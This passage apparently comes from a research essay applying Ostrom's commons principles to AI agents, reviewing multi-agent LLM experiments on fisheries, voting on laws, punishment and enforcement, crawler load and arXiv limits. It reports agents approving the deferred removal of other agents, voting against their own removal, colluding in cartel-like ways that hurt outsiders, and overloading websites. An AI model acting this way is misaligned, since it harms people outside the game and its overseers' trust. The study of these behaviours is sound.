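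An agent that fishes the lake depends on it only for income, so it doesn't need this lake if another lake or line of work would pay as much. Agents would depend more directly on a shared computing cluster or an electricity grid, and might have better reasons to look after those. Even then, they might not need the same things from these resources as people do. If a data centre draws its cooling water from the lake, the agents running there need the water to be plentiful and cold, but they don't need it to be drinkable.

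Many agents could also leave far more easily than a trawler can. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which agents would bid for processors from competing suppliers and negotiate electricity prices directly with producers. An agent in such a market could help overload one region's grid and then buy computing power elsewhere, leaving residents with the overloaded grid. The owner of a data centre can't move it so easily, and may therefore have more reason than the agents running inside it to protect the local electricity supply.

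There is some experimental evidence that real dependence changes how agents behave. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents into simulated worlds that ran for up to 25 days. Each agent lost "energy" every day, could earn more by solving tasks, and dropped out permanently when it ran out. In four of these worlds, the agents gave one another energy 41 times, and 12 of those transfers helped an agent that was running low. In four matched worlds where running out had no consequences, the agents could still see and transfer energy, but they made only one transfer, although they kept competing for access to the tasks. Removing only the instruction to survive, while keeping the consequences, hardly changed how often agents helped one another.

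The stakes seem to have mattered more than the wording, though four worlds of each kind is a small sample. The agents were helping other agents, and the experiment included no outsiders who depended on the agents, so it cannot show whether they would have helped anyone else.

### Whose future counts

A village fisher plans for their family's future. An AI agent might plan for the future of its task, its operator or itself, and which one it plans for can make a large difference to how many fish are left.

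If an operator tells an agent to earn as much as possible from the lake by the end of September, fish left in October don't count toward the task. In the costless example, the agent would catch them all. The operator can prevent this by giving the agent credit for the remaining stock, but an operator who plans to leave in October has little reason to do so. An agent that serves its operator's longer-term interests would in effect adopt the operator's discount rate. A pension fund might be content with 4% a year, while a start-up with six months' cash might not look further ahead than that.

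An agent that kept its own earnings would have its own time horizon, which could be short. If it barely covered its running costs, it would be in much the same position as Ostrom's hungry family. The risk of being shut down could also shorten its horizon. If an agent has a discount rate of 4%, faces a 30% chance each year of being switched off, and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards, it should act as though its discount rate were about 49%. In the example, it would empty the lake. Many people care about those who will live after them. An agent might care about its successors or its operator in the same way, depending on how developers had trained it.

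AI users may nevertheless be more patient than people. An agent doesn't grow old, and one with a well-funded operator doesn't have to take what it can now to survive. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate a discount rate, k, and the value of a reward D days away is divided by 1 + kD. For people k was about 0.013, and for the language models it was between a third and an eighth of that. At these rates, a reward loses half its value for a typical person when it is about 77 days away, and for a model when it is roughly 230 to 615 days away.

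These discount rates do not transfer to a fishery. Even the most patient of these models would want about 59% more for waiting a year, a rate that, taken literally, would lead it to empty the lake too. But people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and models may too. The models were more patient than people on the same questions, and that comparison is more useful than the rates themselves.

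But their patience was not very stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of between one and five years that only the first option could meet. The small model they studied most closely still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not consistently become more willing to wait when the reward was larger and the delay shorter.

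An operator may also be able to change how patient an agent is. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. The models that handled this well also took a long view when answering as AI decision-makers themselves. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a model's internal activity directly, which more than tripled the odds that it favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one. An operator could presumably use such methods to make an agent more patient so that the lake lasts, or less patient to make money quickly.

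It is therefore plausible that AI users would be patient, but they would protect only what they or their operators value. Agents that needed income from the lake for centuries would have a strong reason to keep 50 units of fish in it all that time, and the villagers would still have no drinkable water. The agents would keep the 60 units that the villagers need only if they had a reason unrelated to their catch, such as a rule they could not change or an operator who drank from the lake.

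## Whether AI agents can make rules for a shared resource

If all the users of a commons are AI agents, a rule that protects the villagers has to come from either the agents or a higher authority. Ostrom's third principle leaves rule-making to the users, and since 2024 researchers have been testing how well language-model agents do it. They have mostly tested whether agents can protect themselves, and some groups can, mainly when the resource is plentiful.

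### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulated commons that much of this research builds on. Five copies of a language model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, then all the catches become public and the agents talk. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Otherwise the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake and it will be full again the next month, but if they take more than 50 tons in total, the stock shrinks. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

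Most of the 15 models ruined the resource within about two months. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results. Far better models have since appeared, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment also showed what helped. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk, and most of their talk was negotiation. They also did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as much as they did.

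A newcomer could disrupt cooperation even among agents that had achieved it. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer joined after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare.

### Restraint without rules

Newer agents can sometimes share the GovSim lake without any agreement. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents reason about how their roles and tasks overlap before they act. In one example from the paper, five agents start with a full lake and each asks for 10 tons, though nobody has proposed a quota. The problem is unusually easy because the agents are identical, know exactly how fast the fish breed and only have to divide 50 tons by five.

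Agents did much worse when a resource could not meet everyone's needs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model the role of electricity users who have surplus power by day and need more at night. They shared a reserve that refilled fastest when partly full. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own power on. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the same agents later ran short of power.

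Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users who valued each later round about 5% less than the one before would have kept the reserve going. The agents acted as if they were less patient than that. The patience that language models show on questionnaires may therefore be a poor guide to how they use a scarce resource.

Agents can also hold back for reasons that have little to do with what is at stake. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up short of 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player, there is a known risk that everyone loses whatever they kept. The group gains on average from reaching the target only if that risk is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with people, groups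 reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

All five models except Grok 4.20 contributed about a fair share whether the risk was low or high. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the contribution could help nobody.

| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | The same, with a prompt saying that only the player's own payoff matters | Games that reached the target, over all risk levels |
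|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Generosity cannot explain why agents made payments that helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may default to an equal split. When asked separately which strategy earned more, three of the models usually answered correctly, but they kept paying the same amount. Agents with this default also coped poorly with partners that lacked it. Qwen3-235B usually paid nothing in the last round, and a single Qwen agent could make a group with no margin for error miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

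If the players made a habit of dividing the sustainable catch evenly among themselves, the lake might stay full of fish, but the villagers would get no share because they are not players.

### Agreeing on a norm or a contract

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let agents vote on how to behave. They also made the fishery harder to understand by giving the agents no formula for what their choices would earn, so the agents had to work it out from their own results and those of others. Each agent decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount and starved if its savings ran out. It could also pay to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in plain language, the group voted, and all the agents received the winning text before the next round.

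Gupta and colleagues tested what the vote contributed by removing parts of this arrangement for three of their models. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from one another's results lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50. Those that could only learn from others lasted just 17.6, perhaps because agents imitated whoever had recently caught the most. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if their agents started with selfish norms.

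Voting helped some models more than others. With the vote alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.3. In the full version, with seven models and fast-breeding fish, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at about 30. Some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms fished so little that agents starved. When the fish bred slowly, the smaller models emptied the lake early whatever norms they started with. With only ten runs per condition, the differences between individual models are less certain than the overall benefit of voting.

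These norms bind agents only as far as the agents choose to follow or enforce them, but a contract can do more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma that traps the two herders, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where the result is 0% if nobody cooperates and 100% if everyone does, the models averaged 7% without help. Newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before acting.

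Playing repeatedly with the same partners raised the average to 59%. Showing players each new partner's record raised it to only 32%, or 23% when the record also covered that partner's earlier partners. A mediator that chose moves for everyone who delegated to it achieved 70%. Contracts that committed players to pay one another based on what each did achieved 80%. The agents drafted the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on the drafts.

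Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Under contracts, GPT-4o averaged 45% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, and the excess must have come at other players' expense.

The contracts in these games move points between players and cannot create new ones. They work because a player who gains from another's restraint can give that player points in return. The villagers also gain when the agents leave fish in the lake, but they could use such a contract only if they became parties to it and had something to offer.

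### Laws written as programs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer to Ostrom's cases by letting agents write binding laws for a GovSim fishery. In each round, the five agents fish and then discuss the results. Any of them may propose a law, written as a short computer program, that changes catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury or the membership of the group. A checker runs the program on a copy of the fishery and rejects any law that breaks the basic rules of the game, for example by creating resources out of nothing. If a law is rejected, the agent that proposed it has two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

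Let S be the stock at the start of a round, H the total catch and C the number of fish the lake can hold in the next round. The next round then begins with a stock of

min[C, 2 × max(0, S − H)]

The uncaught fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs 7 units a round and can draw on its savings if its catch falls short. An agent that still cannot find 7 units leaves the game for good. Five agents therefore need 35 units a round. Rehm tested them on three lakes. One has a constant capacity of 100. The other two start at 100 but shrink over the first few rounds, one to 65 and the other to 56.

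The experiment tested eight models, two each from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model played five times in every condition, so each percentage below is out of 40 runs. A run counts as a success if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round at final capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance (100) | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
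| Tight supply (65) | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe scarcity (56) | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under tight supply, the agents can just cover the later shortfall if they save their larger early catches. Under severe scarcity, fishing cannot feed all five for the whole game.

Laws seem to have helped under abundance, where the success rate was 52.5% without them and 75.0% with them. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21% (p = .211). The gain depended on the model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, and four other models improved to five out of five. GPT-5.4 Mini had already succeeded every time without laws, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one with them.

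Mistral Large 3 never succeeded under abundance, with or without laws. Without laws, the agents never overfished and the lake lasted all twelve rounds in every run. But on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, and the others starved even though the lake could have fed all five.

Laws made no clear difference on either of the shrinking lakes. Rehm then tried to improve results under severe scarcity. Letting the models reason at length raised success from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and starting the group with 100 units in its treasury also produced 11 successes. All the groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed some of their members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised success to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

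The treasury's 100 units should have been enough for every group. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents who fish sustainably are 7 units short each round, or 84 over the whole game. Yet 29 of the 40 groups failed. A reserve can spare a group from choosing whom to sacrifice only if its members can agree to spend it, and this treasury paid out nothing until the agents passed a law to share it. The groups still overfished in more than half of the rounds. All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded, as did three each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. No group from the other five models succeeded.

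### Votes on removing a member

A sustainable catch of 28 feeds exactly four agents, so a group facing severe scarcity can save itself by removing one member early. About a fifth of the 2,171 laws that agents proposed in the main experiment included a way to remove someone. When the preview of a law's immediate changes named the agents who would be removed, the law passed only 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for catch limits. Removal clauses that had not yet taken effect were not listed among these changes, and laws containing them passed 7.1% of the time.

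These laws differed in other ways too, so Rehm ran a controlled test. He took a law from one run and changed the condition that triggered the removal. In one version, the law would remove an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. In the other, the removal waited for a later round, and the ballot listed no effects. Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7% of the time.

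Two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote on the deferred version, so most had noticed the clause. Showing them the full program instead of the summary lowered support for both versions, to 4.2% for immediate removal and 35.4% for deferred removal, but the large gap remained. Adding a sentence that named the agent that would eventually be removed reduced support for the deferred law to 32.6%, still about four times the support for immediate removal. In a follow-up test, 15.0% approved an immediate removal when the ballot disclosed that one agent would be removed without naming it, compared with 9.3% when the ballot named the agent. Delay therefore seems to have mattered more than anonymity.

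Telling voting agents that they themselves would later have to leave cut support for the deferred law by 38.6 percentage points, while naming another agent as the one who would leave cut it by only 5.5 points.

Rehm also tested short notes on a simpler removal law. Support for removing another agent fell by only 10 points when the note said that the removed agent would not survive, but by 28 when it required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so they could recognise a harm and still vote for it. Wording also affected whether agents would agree to leave. Under severe scarcity, 91% accepted their own removal when given a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when given one about self-interest. An operator who writes an agent's instructions may therefore influence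 its vote more than any stable view the agent holds.

### Hundreds of agents

Most of these groups had between four and six members, far fewer than the human groups Ostrom studied. Running hundreds of language models in every round is expensive, so for *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. Half of the instructions were for selfish strategies and half for public-spirited ones. The agents were anonymous and could not talk or make rules. In the commons game, each agent takes either a single or a double helping. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a single helping, but is gone after one round if everyone takes a double.

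Public-spirited groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size, up to 256 agents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four with any mix of attitudes, but groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every agent was public-spirited.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who each run an agent and tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. When the agents met in groups of four, 56% ended up public-spirited and welfare reached 91% of the maximum possible. In groups of 64, the figures were 19% and 15%. A selfish agent does less damage to its own group when the group is large. A large group is also much less likely to be entirely public-spirited by chance, and such a group might outperform the rest and be worth copying.

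Copying can also spread cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models multiply, average payoffs with repeated play, mediators or contracts rose to at least 99% of what full cooperation would bring. Without any of these, payoffs fell from 7% to 2%. Imitation seems to strengthen whatever behavior the rules reward, so it matters whether agents have useful rules before they copy one another.

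Large groups of agents can sustain a shared resource even without contracts. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a training method for learning agents simpler than language models. After training, 200 of these agents kept a version of the GovSim fishery going for all twelve months without overusing it. During training, all the agents tried the same catch at the same time, so each learned what happens when everyone takes the same amount. The method made little progress when the agents explored independently. Competing operators seem unlikely to coordinate their agents' training in this way.

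Many of the models in these experiments are small and cheap, and more capable ones may well write better laws. But operators who want thousands of agents will probably choose cheap models too, so the results are relevant to large groups of agents.

### People who are not in the game

In these experiments, the rules affect only the players. GovSim's polluted river has factory owners but nobody living downstream. The agents that Rehm's groups expelled come closest to being outsiders, and even they could vote until they were expelled. After that, their welfare no longer affected whether the run counted as a success.

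No published experiment seems to have given language-model agents a commons that people outside the game depend on, although the field is growing so quickly that one may have gone unnoticed. The nearest design is probably in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), where a model plays with a scripted partner and the experimenters treat the state of the environment as an outcome separate from either player's money. This design can show whether a model will give up money to protect the environment, but not whether it would do so for people.

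Better cooperation among agents could harm outsiders. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a fixed network capacity and told them in a prompt that if everyone lowered their bids by the same proportion, they would all get the same capacity for less money. The agents did so and came close to the best result for the group, but their savings reduced the revenue of the network's owner, who was not a player. The same paper reports cooperation in a game where firms choose how much to produce. If the firms are sellers, this cooperation resembles a cartel, and their customers would pay higher prices.

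Outsiders have already suffered such harms. Willis and colleagues cite automated crawlers that competed to collect training data for language models and overloaded small code-hosting websites, taking some offline. The people who relied on those sites had no say in how often the crawlers visited.

Rehm's ballots give some reason to expect rule-making agents to overlook people like the villagers. Many voters who would have rejected an immediate removal accepted a deferred one, because the ballot showed no effects. Harm to villagers would often be delayed too, since water can take years to become undrinkable. It might never appear on the ballot, because the preview can list only what the simulation tracks, which includes agents, fish and the treasury but not villagers. Naming the villagers might not help much, since names had a large effect when voters saw their own, and villagers don't vote.

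There are good reasons to doubt this inference. The comparison rests on a single law, and the potential victim was another agent. Developers train models to avoid harming people, so agents might protect a human more readily than another agent. The deferred removal also depended on a crisis that might never happen, and a voter can reasonably accept a remote risk while rejecting a certain loss. Voters usually knew about the removal, so their votes do not show what agents would do about a harm they could not discover.

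An experimenter could test much of this by adding villagers who have needs but no vote to the simulation, and varying whether the ballot includes how a law would affect them. Researchers have already run similar experiments with human voters.

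## Monitoring and sanctions when the users are software

Even if the agents on the lake adopted a rule that left enough fish for the villagers, someone would still have to notice when an agent broke it and respond. Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles cover enforcement: monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, and low-cost ways to settle disputes.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, explains the reasoning behind the principles on monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. Even when many people support a rule at first, some will later be tempted to break it, because a person who cheats while everyone else complies can gain a lot. Few systems last long without monitoring. The first penalty can be light, because its main purpose is to show everybody that the monitors noticed. Someone who keeps cheating eventually faces a penalty large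 enough to make cheating not worthwhile. The sixth principle, conflict resolution, is needed because real rules are ambiguous. If users can't easily settle what a rule means, they may stop complying once they see others interpreting it in their own favour.

Good monitoring also allows penalties to be light. Suppose breaking a rule gains a user 10 units. If monitors catch one violation in ten, only a fine of more than 100 will deter a purely selfish user. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of 12 is enough. But watching takes time, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they help. In a model of water theft that Ostrom built with Franz Weissing, cheating stayed in check only if the monitors gained enough from catching a thief to make watching worthwhile. At Alanya, the crew whose turn it is at a site gains by guarding it.

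### Talk, fines and both

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested in a laboratory whether people could keep agreements without an outside enforcer. They compared talk alone, punishment alone and the two together. Ostrom's 2002 chapter reports results from this series of experiments.

Eight people each received 25 tokens a round, which they could put into a shared pool or an activity with a fixed return. The group earned the most if it put 36 tokens into the pool in total. Purely selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and together earn 39% of the possible gain. Real players who had no way to talk or punish did even worse. In the versions with punishment, players could see what each participant, identified by number, had put in, and could pay a fee to have one of them fined.

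| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punish, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

When players could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than with no fines at all. They mostly fined those who had overused the pool, but they fined too much, and some seem to have been retaliating against whoever they thought had fined them. Talking let players reach an agreement, so they knew what counted as cheating. It also did more than inform them of the best strategy, since their behaviour changed for only one round when another researcher, Moir, simply announced that strategy.

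The last row of the table is the most encouraging for self-government, because players broke their agreements only 4% of the time. However, the row includes only groups that chose to have fines, and these groups may have been more cooperative from the start.

The temptation to overharvest also mattered, and it was smaller when participants had 10 tokens each instead of 25. With 10 tokens, repeated talk alone raised groups from 34% of the possible gain to 99%. Ostrom compares having the smaller endowment to cutting trees with a handsaw, and having the larger one to using a chain saw. AI agents that can harvest quickly and with little effort are closer to the chain saw users, so they probably need enforcement more than villagers do.

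### Identity, records and penalties that matter

Ostrom's principles assume that a farmer who steals water can be recognised the next week, that the neighbours will remember the theft, and that a fine or an awkward conversation will hurt. None of these assumptions is certain to hold when the user is a program.

Suppose the lake's rules prescribe a warning for a first offence, a fine for a second and suspension for a third. An operator runs 1,000 agents, and each overfishes once. If every agent has its own record, the operator receives 1,000 warnings and pays nothing. If the record belongs to the operator, the third offence brings suspension. Operators can also avoid the harsher sanctions by replacing or renaming an agent, because the new agent starts with a clean record. Conversely, an operator can give an agent a new model or new instructions but keep its name, and its good record is then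 a poor guide to what it will do next. Attaching records to operators solves much of this, provided somebody can verify who the operators are.

The penalty also has to fall on someone who cares about it. A fine from the operator's account matters to the operator, but it will affect the agent's choices only if the agent's objective includes the money. Suspension from the lake is a weak deterrent if the agent can work on another one that afternoon. Language-model agents do seem to respond to the prospect of removal, at least when they vote. In the ballots that Rehm studied, support for a law fell sharply when agents learned that they would be the ones to leave.

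In other respects, software is much easier to police than people. A shared computer can log every request with almost no effort, so nobody has to give up a day's fishing to keep watch. Such a log should also avoid the mistakes that made fines backfire in the example of the two herders. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar design for markets, with a public rulebook of sanctions, automatic enforcement, and a log whose existing entries cannot be changed. It argues that instructions in an agent's prompt do not bind the agent the way an institution does. Automatic enforcement also means that nobody has to take the trouble to punish, and a program does not take bribes as the underpaid foresters did.

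A log holds only what its designers chose to record. Automatic enforcement can also make Ostrom's sixth principle, on resolving disputes, more important, because a badly written rule will penalise every honest agent it applies to before anyone has time to object. The log can show that an agent landed 12 tonnes against a quota of 10, but some kind of court would have to decide whether the quota was supposed to apply to diseased fish that the agent was clearing from the lake.

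### Ostrom's principles as formal rules

Computer scientists were working on this well before language models could act as agents. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) translates six of Ostrom's eight principles, including these three, into the Event Calculus, a logical language for stating how events change what is true. It addresses systems such as electricity grids and cloud computing, where programs with different owners share a limited resource and decisions must be made too fast for a human operator.

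Their framework separates what an agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do and what its role empowers it to do. On the lake, an agent might be able to land 30 tonnes but have permission for only 10, and only the agent that currently holds the office of allocator could change that figure. The members can give the office to another agent if the allocator performs badly. The framework is designed for agents that break rules by mistake as well as deliberately, which is a good reason to start with small penalties.

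In simulations, institutions with these rules lasted longer and kept more of their members. Monitoring used up resources in these experiments, and the right amount depended on how often members cheated. Pitt and his co-authors conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for institutions of this kind to endure. That seems too strong as a general claim, because they tested their own version of the principles in their own simulated world. The evidence from human commons is less consistent, since the review by Cox and colleagues includes successful commons that had no graduated sanctions and failed ones that did.

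### How language-model agents punish

Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour in advance, so whether it will punish has to be tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test. In each round, seven copies of a model chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could do neither. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. The ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 among people in the earlier experiment that the design was based on, but about 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o did not punish at all.

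This reluctance did not always hurt cooperation. Llama agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, about the same as people. Rewards also waste fewer tokens, since a punishment leaves the giver and the target with four fewer tokens between them, while a reward leaves their combined total unchanged. But o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens. All of these models are now old.

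Agents that write their own rules may also avoid peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed and voted on rules in three games. In 30 runs, no group proposed a rule that members should spend tokens to punish one another. An automated search for good rules did find one, which told agents to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less than the maximum. In the game where players contribute to a shared pool, groups with the rules from the search scored 0.47 on a measure of stability, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

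The contrast is a little less stark because one of the agents' own rules was a 5% penalty for low contributions. They were apparently willing to have penalties but did not ask one another to pay for them. Rehm's agents also wrote fines into their laws. The imposed rule still forced agents to contribute when the experimenters changed the game so that contributions destroyed value. Groups under that rule then did worse than the groups that had written their own rules (0.48 against 0.54).

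Evidence is mixed on whether punishment changes what agents do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the option to punish slightly lowered contributions among small Qwen 2.5 models, while in the human data it raised them by about 12 tokens out of 20. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a case in which low contributors gave more after a model punished them.

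In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in one simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Any agent could cheat by accepting a trade and keeping the goods it received without delivering its own. The agents could always talk to each other. From round 51, the experimenters added growing numbers of programs that always cheated.

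| Arrangement | How it worked | Average gain per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides hand it over, so neither can cheat | 1,556 |
| Automatic regulator | A warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No enforcement | 1,209 |
| Complaints court | Filing costs 1; a guilty trader pays 5 and the victim receives 3 | 852 |
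| Peer fines | Any agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The regulator most closely matches Ostrom's fifth principle and produced the most equal gains. The court resembles the sixth, but agents seldom used it, although a successful complaint earned the victim 2 units after the fee. Ng and Shen think the risk of a fine for a mistaken complaint deterred agents. They attribute the poor result of peer fines to agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, since a market in which nobody punished should have done about as well as one with talk only. Perhaps the fines themselves destroyed value, as they did in the human experiment without talk.

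Each arrangement was run only once, so the small difference between the regulator and talk alone may be due to chance. Mediation's large lead is more believable, because Tewolde and colleagues also found that mediators worked well. Mediation makes cheating impossible for those who choose it, so there is nothing to punish. This is often possible with software but seldom among people sharing a real lake.

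Where agents do have to report one another, somebody needs to judge the reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a fishery, a social media platform and a market for chatbots, in which half of the agents were prone to break the rules. Agents could report each other, a small model checked the reports, and confirmed violators were removed. The most consistent design gave each agent a reliability score based on v accurate and f false reports:

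score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

The constant k sets how heavily false reports count. If k is 3, an agent starts at 0.67 and drops to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. An agent that makes one false report and then four accurate ones recovers to 0.60. This design came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, though in one version of the fishery a simpler score without the rising penalty did better. It works much like graduated sanctions, but it applies to the agents' credibility as witnesses, and the penalty for overfishing was still immediate removal.

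Graduated penalties for the violation itself remain poorly tested. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) includes a detailed scale of penalties in its rules for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, but in 500-round simulations no agent did enough to trigger one. The agents' poor reputations had already reduced their influence.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, addresses this gap. They argue that well-behaved agents can still produce bad results together, so researchers should test a model inside the institution where it will work. They want to know what makes a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than calling for more punishment. They propose experiments that vary the resource, the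 group, the method of enforcement and how offenders can make amends. Reversibility matters because several of the experiments above simply remove offenders, and an agent removed by mistake cannot return.

### Crawlers on the open web

Automated users already draw on resources that people maintain. For example, programs called crawlers fetch web pages in bulk, often to train AI models or help them answer questions. Servers can handle only so many requests at once, so heavy crawling leaves less capacity for human readers.

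The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Popular pages cost little to serve because copies are stored in data centres close to readers. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, which the foundation's central data centres have to supply.

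Many sites use a file called robots.txt to state which pages each crawler may fetch. The convention dates from 1994. Under the internet standard that formalised it in 2022, these rules are not a form of access control, and compliance is voluntary. The site has no penalty for crawlers that break the rules, and because each crawler supplies its own name, the site can't reliably tie a record of conduct to a particular crawler.

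Some newer schemes add the missing monitoring and sanctions. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system that lets sites set a price per page. To pay, a crawler has to be registered and sign its requests cryptographically. A crawler that doesn't pay gets an error message instead of the page. The Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access through a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise. Losing access is a real penalty for a company that needs fresh pages for its product.

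The sites' owners control these gates, and their needs differ somewhat from their readers' needs. Payments from AI companies can cover the cost of servers, but Wikipedia also depends on readers who become editors and donors. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. Monitoring server load alone would not detect this decline, which the foundation attributed partly to AI tools and search engines that answer questions directly.

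### arXiv's limit on papers

At arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them, the scarce resource is moderators' time. AI has made papers much quicker to write, but a moderator still has to check each one. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers. From October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

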